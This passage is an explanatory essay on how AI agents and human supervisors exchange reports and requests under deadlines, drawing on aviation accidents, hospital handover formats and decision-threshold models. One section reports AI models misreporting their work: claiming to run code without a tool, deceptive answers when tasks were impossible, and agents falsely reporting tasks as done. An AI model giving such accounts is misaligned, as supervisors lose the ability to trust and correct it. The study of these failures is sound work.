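# Escalation channels between AI systems and human supervisors under time pressure

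## What an escalation channel is and how it can go wrong

An escalation channel is the agreed route by which an AI system and its human supervisor exchange reports, requests, refusals and answers, along with the forms those messages take and the rules for replying. Any system that acts on its own for a while but still answers to a human needs one. An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of its own actions) may pause to ask permission before it deletes a file. A driverless car that cannot interpret a junction may ask a person in an office for advice. Pilots and air traffic controllers have used similar channels for decades, and much of the evidence on how such channels fail comes from aviation.

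Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the human's job as shifting from commanding to supervising. The supervisor follows work in progress, steps in when necessary, and divides limited attention among several agents. An escalation rule therefore has to balance the disruption of interrupting somebody against the risk that an agent acting alone does something irreversible. A badly worded request can be cleared up with one more email when there are days to spare, but there may be no time for a second message when only minutes or seconds are left.

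### The parts of a channel

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent is repairing a company's failing payments database. The agent can reach a duty engineer by phone. A batch of payments runs in ten minutes.

The agent is the sender here, and the engineer is the supervisor, the person with authority to answer, correct, stop or take over from the system. The message is what the agent tells her, and the reply is what she sends back. The deadline is the moment after which an answer can no longer change the outcome. It comes some time before the ten minutes are up, because the engineer's decision will take time to carry out. The fallback is what the agent does if no answer has come by the deadline.

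Published designs for agent software differ a good deal on those last two parts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines "escalate" as an interruption that sends a decision to a higher authority and resumes the agent's work only when that authority responds. The definition sets no deadline, so an agent that follows it exactly waits as long as the human takes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, specifies what happens after a request for approval. The agent continues if the person approves, and the action terminates if the person rejects it. If time runs out, the action terminates or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation configured it.

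*Faramesh* (2026) also lets a suspended action expire, and it adds a check that could matter when approval arrives late. Human approval updates the recorded state of the system, and the software then evaluates the action again against that state before releasing it, so a change in the meantime can still block it.

Holding and terminating are safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is doubtful for the payments agent, because pausing the repair does not pause the batch. Other fields choose a fallback that suits the machine. A driverless car's fallback is to reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes rollback to a stable state as the equivalent for information systems. An aeroplane cannot pull over, so the *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025) of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines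 a "hold procedure", a predetermined manoeuvre that keeps an aircraft inside a specified airspace while it awaits clearance. The glossary also defines "flight termination", the deliberate ending of a drone's flight when its control link is lost and cannot be recovered.

### Messages and replies

A system can send three kinds of message. In a status report, it describes the situation without asking for anything. In a request, it asks the supervisor to answer, decide or take over. In a refusal, it declines an intervention or a request for one. Supervisors can also send refusals.

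Aviation uses fixed phrases to separate reports from requests. A pilot who radios "minimum fuel" is telling the controller that the aircraft can accept little or no delay in reaching its destination. This is not an emergency, as AOPA's *Training tip the official word* explains to student pilots, but "mayday fuel" is. According to *Fuel Emergencies*, a guide for controllers, a controller who hears "mayday fuel" asks how many people are on board and whether there are dangerous goods, informs the airport's emergency services and has towing equipment put on standby. A controller normally takes none of these steps for "minimum fuel", and instead answers "roger" and tells the pilot what delay to expect.

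An agent has to judge whether to send a report or a request, and a distinction from air traffic control can help. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) distinguishes an anomaly, which is a deviation in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the process is not coping or soon will not be. A failing database is an anomaly, which the agent can just report. If the agent judges that it is unlikely to finish the repair before the batch runs, that is an exception and calls for a request.

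*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal AI agent, distinguishes a request for permission to use a tool from a question the agent asks because it lacks information. Confusing the two can lead to an action the supervisor didn't mean to approve. If the agent asks "Is the backup copy complete?" and she answers "yes, fine", she may believe she has only confirmed that the copy is complete, while the agent treats her answer as if it had asked "May I switch to the backup copy?"

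The replies a supervisor can give depend partly on the software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the options in current products. The simplest interface lets the supervisor only allow or deny an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the supervisor edit the action's details before approving it. An allow-or-deny interface has no equivalent of "stand by", a long-standing reply in radio procedure. According to 123ATC's *Stand By*, a copy of the FAA's definition, the phrase asks the other party to pause for a few seconds and is neither an approval nor a denial. If the delay is lengthy, the caller should make contact again.

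The FAA glossary gives "go ahead" an equally narrow meaning on the radio, restricting it to "proceed with your message." An engineer who picks up the phone at night and says "go ahead" most likely means the same thing, but an agent that opened the call by describing its plan could take the words as permission to carry it out.

A supervisor can also intervene unprompted, by giving a stop command (an instruction to halt immediately) or by taking control herself. A system might refuse these interventions. If told to stop, the payments agent might reply that it is halfway through moving records and that stopping now would leave the two copies inconsistent.

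### Four errors

A missed request is one that the system should have sent and did not. The supervisor cannot correct a repair she has not heard about. A request that comes too late is nearly as harmful. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where human workers could take over chats from an AI agent. The workers could generally make up for the agent's technical limits, though this took extra time, but they were much less able to rescue a conversation once the customer was already upset. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the software had flagged the chat, resolved problems effectively and partly reversed the damage. A customer's patience sets a less strict deadline than a payments run, so the result applies only loosely, but here too help lost much of its value before the chat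 was over.

A needless request, one the system could safely have done without, is also the system's error. Each one takes a little of the supervisor's time. The greater harm comes later, when she has seen so many prompts that she clicks "approve" by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) contrasts this "approval fatigue" with the irreversible damage that follows when an agent asks too seldom. Reducing one error therefore risks increasing the other. Needless requests can also crowd out necessary ones when many systems call at once. A power cut in San Francisco exposed this danger in a fleet of driverless cars.

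A supervisor can misread a request by not recognising it as one, or by taking it to ask for something different or less urgent. The sender's wording often contributes to the mistake. Misreading is harmful because both sides may think the matter is settled, so neither uses the time that is left. Instructions from the supervisor can be misread too. FAA's *Readback Hearback* quotes an accident in which a controller told an airliner to descend "[to/two] four zero zero", which could mean 2,400 feet or 400. The pilot answered "Okay, four zero zero", and the recording ends two minutes later with the sound of impact. A supervisor may also understand the question but answer it wrongly, as happened when a driverless car in Austin asked a remote assistant about a school bus.

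A false refusal occurs when a supervisor turns down a request that the facts at the time warranted. She may have a sensible reason, such as the agent having already called twice that night about nothing, but the refusal is still false. The harm is whatever the help or permission would have prevented.

The system commits a false refusal when it declines help it needs, or does not yield to a stop or a takeover when it should. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes a case from April 1994, when the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally engaged the mode that makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb away. The pilots kept trying to land. The autopilot was using the pitch trim to climb while they used the elevator to descend, and they could not work out that they were fighting the trim. The autopilot's design at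 the time did not let them override it by pushing against the stick, which made this a false refusal even though the system sent no message refusing the takeover. The aircraft pitched up almost to the vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

### What time pressure changes

With time in hand, a request can be thorough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent should hand over when it escalates:

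- the original goal, word for word
- what it has done, what has failed and where things now stand
- the reason for escalating, with the evidence
- the saved state of the work, so that it can resume without starting again
- a suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion

That package works well if the engineer has a screen and an hour to read it. Over the phone, with a payments run approaching, the agent has time for perhaps three sentences. It can't send the saved state by voice, and the obvious next things to cut are the evidence and the failed attempts, which the engineer would need in order to question the suggestion.

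A short message can still be good if someone has decided beforehand what it must contain. For example, under the FAA glossary, a pilot reporting fuel remaining should give the approximate number of minutes the flight can continue, including reserve fuel and an allowance for gauge error. The controller then doesn't have to calculate the deadline from a quantity of fuel.

Time pressure also leads people to skip checks. The standard check on spoken messages is the read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. Monan (1988), in *Human Factors in Aviation Operations*, examined 417 incidents over a 29-month period in which pilots or controllers misheard, misunderstood or otherwise mishandled the numbers in a radio message. In 232 of them, the aircraft departed from its assigned altitude. Often the pilot did read the number back, but got it wrong, and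 the controller did not catch the error. Official guidance at the time even allowed for such lapses, noting that a controller with urgent instructions for other aircraft might watch the pilot's response on radar. Monan points out that radar shows the error only after the pilot has acted on it.

People, mostly airline crews, chose to report these incidents, so the reports show how the check fails but not how often. The same limit applies to the larger count in NASA's *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System*, which found problems in passing information in over 70% of 28,000 reports from 1976 to 1981.

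The pilots in Monan's incidents took a controller's silence after a read-back as confirmation. FAA guidance warns against this, especially at peak traffic, when a controller is most likely to be silent because he is busy with someone else. Similarly, if the engineer stops talking halfway through the call, the payments agent can't tell whether she is thinking, has agreed, or has been cut off.

### Approval, veto and watching

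How the agent should treat that silence depends on the kind of supervision it is under. The usual reference is a list of ten levels of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work in the 1970s, which Dekker and Woods reproduce. At the fifth level, the system carries out its suggestion only if the supervisor approves. At the sixth, it gives her a limited time to veto, then acts. At the seventh, it acts without waiting and always informs her afterwards. At higher levels, it informs her only if she asks or if it decides to.

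If the agent needs an engineer's approval for a repair, it treats silence as a no, so an engineer who misses the call in effect blocks the repair. If she has a veto instead, the agent treats silence as a yes and goes ahead. If she is only watching, the agent hasn't asked her anything, so it can't infer anything from her silence, and she has to start any intervention herself.

The more common terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are looser. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "human in the loop" for a system that cannot complete any task without human confirmation, but it also describes the user as correcting decisions the system has already made automatically, which is closer to watching. Many real systems deliberately mix the forms. The design in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk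 ones without asking, and sends the rest to a person for approval.

The levels also don't measure how much control a person has. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting automation and human control on a single scale, where more of one means less of the other, and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. For example, a payments agent could work very fast without asking permission and still stop immediately when told to.

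Watching may be a supervisor's hardest duty, although it sounds like the lightest. Dekker and Woods gave four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. In their scenario, one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting a climb, so nobody knew its altitude. The group considered taking control of all the incoming traffic, which one member called "a mad scramble", then taking only the leading aircraft, and then just issuing a warning. They agreed on none of these, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything at all.

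Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Someone who intervenes early has little evidence to justify it, but waiting for the evidence means taking over a situation that has already deteriorated. They argue that an automatic alarm does not remove the problem because its threshold is typically too early or too late. The study used a single small group working from static displays, so it is better evidence of how the dilemma arises than of how often. It also set no hard time limit, whereas the duty engineer has less than ten minutes.

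## Status reports: what a short or partial report leads the supervisor to believe

A supervisor who is only watching learns most of what she knows about the work from status reports. She uses each one to decide whether to act, so a report should be judged by what she believes after hearing it. It can mislead her even if every sentence in it is true.

In the payments example, the engineer needs to know the current state (the database is down) and the trend, because a repair that is 60% done calls for a different decision if it is slowing down than if it is speeding up. She also needs to know how much time is left before the batch runs, and what the agent will do next if she doesn't reply, so she can judge whether it is safe not to. Finally, she needs to know what the agent hasn't checked, which is the easiest item to leave out because a short message looks complete without it.

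### An inference stated as fact: the Colorado landing

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over a small aircraft when nobody on board can fly it, chooses an airport, lands there and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which covers the first three models certified in 2020, the aircraft automatically makes an emergency descent after losing cabin pressure. Autoland then checks for pilot input and activates if it detects none. It broadcasts a mayday, pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic, and then transmits a fixed-format message. The message contains the call sign, the words "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing.

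Autoland's broadcast is a good report in most respects, since it covers the present state, the next action and the time left. But Autoland detects that nobody has touched the controls, and the broadcast states the most likely explanation, that the pilot is incapacitated, as if the system had observed it.

On 20 December 2025 that explanation was wrong. A King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reproduces the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. According to the operator, the pilots put on oxygen masks immediately and the emergency systems engaged automatically. The pilots then chose to leave Autoland engaged, citing cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained loss of pressure and the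 system's "all-or-nothing" design, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. This is their employer's account, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, investigated the event.

According to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, the tower at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport began clearing the airspace at 2:05 p.m. Within a minute, a controller told another pilot that the King Air was "nordo", meaning it had no working radio. The first automated call on the tower's own frequency came about five minutes later. So the tower already thought the aircraft was silent, and the words "pilot incapacitation" fitted that belief. Shortly before touchdown, a controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway, "if you can hear me". The tower closed the airport and sent out rescue vehicles. A fire service camera then filmed two people with backpacks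 who had climbed out unaided.

The estimate of time left also looks doubtful. Published transcripts of the first tower call give 19 minutes to landing. By AOPA's timings, the aircraft landed only eight or nine minutes after that call, so either the estimate or the transcription was wrong.

The tower frequency carried only the automated voice, but a correct report went out on the emergency frequency. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard someone on that frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. Another pilot nearby recorded one of the King Air's crew explaining that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio added that the crew couldn't switch without cancelling Autoland.

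Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company "designed it so that it would work if they were able to do nothing". Garmin had thought less about what a conscious pilot would want, such as control of the radio.

Nobody was hurt, and clearing the runway was sensible whether or not the pilots were conscious. If a system has to assume something, there is a case for assuming the graver possibility. But the false belief that the pilots were incapacitated could still have mattered. According to the FAA, Autoland does not avoid other traffic, account for people or equipment on the runway, or change its route on a controller's instructions, and it can't abandon a landing and go around. If a vehicle had stalled on the runway, controllers would most have needed to know that two capable pilots were on board, and the broadcast implied the opposite.

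"No pilot response" would have been accurate and only one word longer than "pilot incapacitation". It would have let a controller prepare for the worst while still trying to reach the crew. The choice of words matters beyond this event because more than 2,500 aircraft now carry the system (Walsh, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026). A Garmin spokeswoman quoted in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) said that the company was learning from the event and that the system had "performed as expected". The company can have something to learn even if the system performed as expected, because the system did what its designers specified for a situation it had misidentified.

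### Ambiguous words and a damaged transmission: Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport caused many flights to be diverted to Los Rodeos airport on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the usual taxi route there, so a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan Am Boeing 747 had to taxi along the runway. Low cloud then hid both planes from the tower, and the controller and the two crews depended on radio reports to know where each plane was.

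The KLM aircraft reached the end of the runway and turned round. The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study that draws on the Spanish accident report, gives the exchange that followed. The KLM copilot told the tower that they were ready for takeoff and waiting for their clearance. The controller replied with a route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly once airborne but does not permit takeoff. The clearance included the words "right turn after takeoff". The copilot repeated the route and added, "we're now at takeoff." The captain had released the brakes while the copilot was still speaking.

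The copilot's phrase could describe a position or an action, and the tower took it to mean that the aircraft was waiting at the takeoff position. The Pan Am crew did not hear it as a clear sign of a takeoff either. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, "no-one, or hardly anyone" understood that the aircraft was taking off. They had no deadline and knew there had been a crash, so closer attention in the tower would probably not have been enough.

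The controller answered, "OK ... Stand by for takeoff, I will call you." At almost the same moment, the Pan Am crew, wanting to make their position clear, transmitted that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered and produced a squeal in the KLM cockpit. According to Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979), the controller began speaking at 17:06:18.19, and the squeal started 1.2 seconds later and lasted beyond the end of his sentence. The KLM crew therefore heard "OK" clearly and the instruction to stand by through the noise.

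The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) calls the controller's "OK" incorrect but irrelevant, because the takeoff had started about six and a half seconds earlier. The report is right that the "OK" did not start the takeoff, but it is less convincing about why the crew continued, since they had heard what sounded like assent and only a blurred version of the order to wait.

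There was one more chance to avoid the collision when the controller asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear, and Pan Am agreed. Both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit, and both implied, without stating it, that an aircraft was on the runway. The KLM flight engineer worked this out and asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain replied with an emphatic yes. The aircraft collided about thirteen seconds later, killing 583 people.

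The Spanish report identifies the KLM captain's actions as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance and did not stop when he heard that Pan Am was still on the runway. The report lists the language used and the overlapping calls as contributing factors. It also describes a crew under pressure as they approached a strict legal limit on duty hours and visibility got worse. A listener in that position is likely to interpret an ambiguous phrase as what he hopes to hear.

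The investigators recommended using standard, unequivocal language, keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances, and leaving time between the route clearance and permission to take off. According to NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, officials introduced standard phrasing worldwide after the accident. A software team could apply the same rule by reserving one word for an irreversible step. An agent that reports "I'm at the switchover" may be preparing to move payments to the backup or already moving them. If "switching" always means that the move has begun, the engineer can tell from the report whether it has.

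Interference can block part of a message even when its wording is fixed. The NTSB (2026), the American accident investigator, describes a case from the 2025 collision between a military helicopter and an airliner near Washington. About 20 seconds before impact, a controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight and then told them to "pass behind that C-R-J", meaning the airliner. Somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked "pass behind that". The instructor pilot answered that they had the aircraft in sight. This reply fit the part of the message that had come through, so it gave the controller no sign that the rest was missing.

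### An alarm that stops: Air France 447

The third fault involves no words. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice disturbed the airspeed probes and made their readings unreliable. The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

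A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds on Air France Flight 447. The pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, which summarizes the findings of the French investigator, the BEA. The aircraft's displays did not directly show the angle at which the wings met the air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew either thought the warning was false or mistook the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast.

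The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* explains why. The warning depends on readings of the wing angle, which the aircraft's systems treat as invalid and ignore when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, a speed far outside normal flight.

The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:40, a few seconds before this happened, so he had to make sense of the situation just as its clearest signal disappeared. About half a minute later the copilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The speed readings became valid again and the warning came back on. To anyone judging by the alarm, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the problem. The aircraft hit the sea about two minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

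The signal was defective because silence could mean "not stalled" or "unable to tell", and the crew had no way to distinguish the two. The evidence does not establish that they took the silence for recovery, since they had not responded to the warning while it was sounding either. *Flying* reports that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

Software monitoring can easily fail in the same way. Suppose the payments agent counts error messages from the database. If the database stops responding entirely, the count falls to zero. If the agent then reports "no errors for two minutes", the engineer becomes more confident that the database is working when it has actually stopped responding. An accurate report would be "no data since 01:49".

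### How well agents describe their own work

An AI agent can produce all three faults, and it can also report work it never did. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model described running code when it had no tool for doing so. When asked for a large prime number, it claimed to have found and tested one with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, it blamed a copying mistake. The researchers were deliberately searching for such behaviour, so their examples don't show how often it happens.

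OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often its models responded deceptively. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, such as missing network access, and checked whether they admitted it. The o3 model responded deceptively in 47% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning model in 17%. In another test, OpenAI disabled the web browsing tool or made it return errors, and o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning model in 11%. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

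The test figures are higher than the traffic figures and are probably the better guide to reports made during a failure. An agent escalates when something has gone wrong, and its situation then resembles a coding task with an insurmountable obstacle more than an average conversation. But the test figures come from a developer testing its own models, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. The drop in the rate from the first model to the second also suggests that training can reduce the problem considerably.

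*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) studied agents with more freedom. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. In several of the eleven cases the paper describes, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. In one case, an agent that had promised to delete a confidential email reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone, but the message remained on the provider's server. This resembles the Autoland fault, because the agent reported a result after doing something that would often lead to it. The study gives no error rate, and some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail.

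An engineer on the phone at night can't compare the agent's account with the log of its actions, as a supervisor with time could, so any checking has to happen before the report reaches her.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospitals face a similar problem when a nurse phones a doctor at night or one shift takes over from another. SBAR, a format that clinicians adapted from the US Navy's nuclear submarines, puts the message in a fixed order:

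- **Situation:** who is calling, about which patient, and what is wrong now
- **Background:** the history and measurements that bear on it
- **Assessment:** what the caller thinks is happening
- **Recommendation:** what the caller wants done, and how soon

Separating background from assessment guards against the fault in the Colorado broadcast. "No pilot input" would go under background and "probably incapacitated" under assessment, so the listener would know that the second is a judgement. The recommendation makes the message a request, so an agent sending only a status report would instead state what it intends to do next.

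The evidence for SBAR is moderate. *Impact of the Communication and Patient Hand-off Tool SBAR on Patient Safety* (Müller et al., 2018) reviewed eleven studies that measured 26 patient outcomes in total, eight of which improved significantly. The evidence was strongest where staff used SBAR to structure phone calls, which is encouraging for an agent that has to call an engineer.

I-PASS is a longer format for handing over a whole patient:

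- **Illness severity:** a single label, such as stable, unstable or "watcher", which means a patient who may get worse
- **Patient summary:** the diagnosis, the events so far and the plan
- **Action list:** what remains to be done, by whom and by when
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the person taking over summarises what they heard and asks questions

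The first item gives the trend in one word, and the fourth covers what the sender is unsure about. The last is a form of read-back in which the receiver restates the meaning instead of just repeating the words.

Starmer and colleagues (2014) ran the main trial, reported in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors in the children's units of nine North American hospitals and compared error rates before and after, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so the improvement did not come from talking for longer.

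The trial had no control group, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the improvement. That is less likely because harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, going from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions. A general improvement in care or a change in how staff recorded harm might have changed that rate too. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also combined the format with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the trial can't show how much the five headings achieved by themselves.

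That last limit matters most for an AI sender. A doctor who leaves a heading blank usually notices and looks for the missing information, but a language model can fill every heading fluently whether or not it has the information, and the complete form may make a bad report more convincing. The headings work better for AI reports if software fills in as many as possible directly from the logs, including the percentage complete, the clock times and the age of the latest data. The model would then write only the assessment, which the engineer already knows to treat as opinion. Nobody has tested this division of labour as thoroughly as hospitals have tested I-PASS.

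### Two reports of thirty words

Suppose the payments batch runs at 02:00 and the agent calls at 01:51. The repair is 60% complete and slowing, and the agent expects to finish at about 01:58. It has confirmed that the backup database answers a connection but has not examined the data in it. A bad report of thirty words might be:

> Database repair is going well. I found the fault and fixed the main table. The backup is healthy. I'm still checking a few records. I'll update you when everything's finished.

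The report leads the engineer to believe that the worst is over, that she has a working backup, and that nothing will happen until the agent calls with good news. She doesn't know that the database is still down or that there is a deadline, so she will probably go back to bed. The agent overstated its evidence when it wrote "The backup is healthy", because it had only inferred this from a successful connection. The final sentence also leads her to take silence as a sign of progress, so if the agent crashes at 01:53, she will assume that it is still working.

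With the same number of words, the agent could have told her this:

> The payments database is down. The repair is 60 percent complete but slowing. It should finish around 01:58, and the batch starts at 02:00. I'll continue the repair and call at 01:55 regardless. I haven't tested the backup copy.

She now knows that there is a two-minute margin and that it may shrink. She can use the next few minutes to check the backup herself or find out who can delay the batch. The clock times stay correct even if she hears the message late, unlike "in nine minutes". Because of the promise to call "regardless", she will know that something has gone wrong if 01:55 passes without a call, and she will still have five minutes to act.

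The better report leaves out the cause of the fault and what the agent has already fixed, so an engineer who wanted to take over the repair would have to ask about both. She can do so because she knows from the report how much time she has to ask.

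## When to ask for help as the deadline approaches

In the better of the two reports, the agent told the engineer how things stood but did not ask her for anything. Now suppose the repair might not finish before the batch runs, and the agent could run the payments from the backup copy instead. After a quick look at the data, it is 90% sure the copy is sound. It must decide whether to switch to the copy on its own judgement or ask her first.

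### The threshold rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this kind of choice by comparing two costs. Asking costs the supervisor some time and effort, whatever she answers. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and the full price of an error if it is wrong. If the agent has a chance p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average. The agent should ask when this exceeds the cost of asking, which is the same as saying that it should ask when

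> p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error does four times as much harm as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. Suppose that paying from a bad copy would do the company 100 units of harm and a phone call would do 2. The agent should then call whenever it is less than 98% sure. An agent that is 90% sure should call, because switching without asking would do 10 units of harm on average, five times as much as the call.

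Overconfidence lowers the threshold an agent actually applies before acting alone. An agent that overrates its chances by ten percentage points believes it has reached 98% when the true figure is 88%. It then acts alone when the expected loss from acting is as high as 12, compared with 2 for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss grows with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

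An agent that underrates itself by ten points would never reach 98%, so it would ask every time, and each needless call would waste at most 2. When errors do far more harm than questions, it is therefore safer for the agent to underrate itself than to overrate itself, at least until the engineer stops paying attention to its calls.

### Adding a deadline

The rule assumes that an answer arrives at once and is correct, but neither is certain at night, minutes before the deadline. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while work stops, and users' loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. It leaves combining these into a decision rule for later research.

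The following extension of the threshold rule is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. With a deadline, the cost of asking has four parts:

- the supervisor's effort
- the expected wait, at so much a minute
- the chance that no answer comes in time, multiplied by the cost of the fallback
- the chance that she answers in time but wrongly, multiplied by the cost of an error

An error still costs 100, the engineer's effort costs 2, and each minute of waiting costs 1. She takes four minutes to reply on average, and her reply times follow an exponential distribution, so she is equally likely to pick up in the next minute however long the phone has been ringing. Two per cent of her answers are wrong. If she hasn't answered by the deadline, the agent holds the batch until morning, which costs 20 in late charges.

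The chance of getting no answer in time is e^(−10/4), or about 8%, with ten minutes left, and e^(−2/4), or about 61%, with two minutes left. The last column of the table also uses two minutes but assumes the fallback does less harm.

| | 10 minutes left, fallback costs 20 | 2 minutes left, fallback costs 20 | 2 minutes left, fallback costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's effort | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
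| Expected wait | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| No answer in time | 1.6 | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Wrong answer | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total cost of asking** | **9.1** | **16.5** | **7.4** |
| **Cost of acting alone** | **10** | **10** | **10** |

With ten minutes left, asking the supervisor is slightly better than switching without her. With two minutes left and the same fallback, asking is much worse than switching, because the agent will probably end up holding the batch anyway. The two options are equally good with about 7.8 minutes left, and asking is not worthwhile after that.

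The confidence threshold for acting alone also falls as the deadline approaches. It is 98% if answers are instant and always correct, about 91% with ten minutes left and about 84% with two. An agent that is 85% sure with two minutes left would do better to switch without asking, although it will be wrong about one time in seven.

### A cheap fallback

That result depends heavily on the fallback. If holding the batch costs only 5, asking with two minutes left costs about 7.4, and a late request is again better than acting alone. The company might achieve this by arranging a later payment slot with its bank. A faster engineer would help less, because even if she replied in two minutes on average instead of four, asking would still cost about 11.9 with the expensive fallback. The company can also arrange the fallback weeks in advance, whereas it has little control over how soon somebody wakes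 up.

The table leaves out the option of taking the fallback without asking. When holding the batch costs 5, holding it immediately costs less than asking or switching. An agent with permission to hold the batch should therefore do so and then tell the engineer. The late request is the best choice only if the agent can't do that, for example because company rules require it to try to reach someone before holding payments. When holding costs 20, asking with ten minutes left is better than holding immediately or switching. A low-cost fallback limits the company's loss if a late request goes unanswered, and it may make the request unnecessary.

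### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Designers of office software faced this three-way choice long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

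Horvitz gives each option one value for the case where the user wants the service and another for the case where the user doesn't. For example, using invented values from 0 to 1:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Asking is always a little worse than guessing correctly, but it is never very bad, so it is the best choice when the program is unsure. With these values, LookOut should do nothing below a probability of 25%, act above 89%, and ask in between.

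The thresholds shift with the user's circumstances. A rushed user loses more when the program fails to offer help he wants, so the program should step in at a lower probability that he wants it. If the value of doing nothing when he wants help falls from the table's 0.3 to zero, LookOut should start asking at 18% instead of 25%. Someone absorbed in other work finds an unwanted interruption more annoying, which raises the threshold. If the value of an unwanted question falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. In an emergency, a supervisor is often both rushed and absorbed, so the two effects work against each other.

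If the user ignored LookOut's question, it waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely he was to want the service, and then withdrew. This was a good fallback because an unscheduled meeting does little harm and the user could still click an icon to start the program. Horvitz's measurements concern when to make the offer (users took longer to be ready for it after a long email), and he doesn't report whether the thresholds left users better off. A later office assistant provides more useful evidence on that question, partly because its first version failed badly.

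### Handing a decision back and forth

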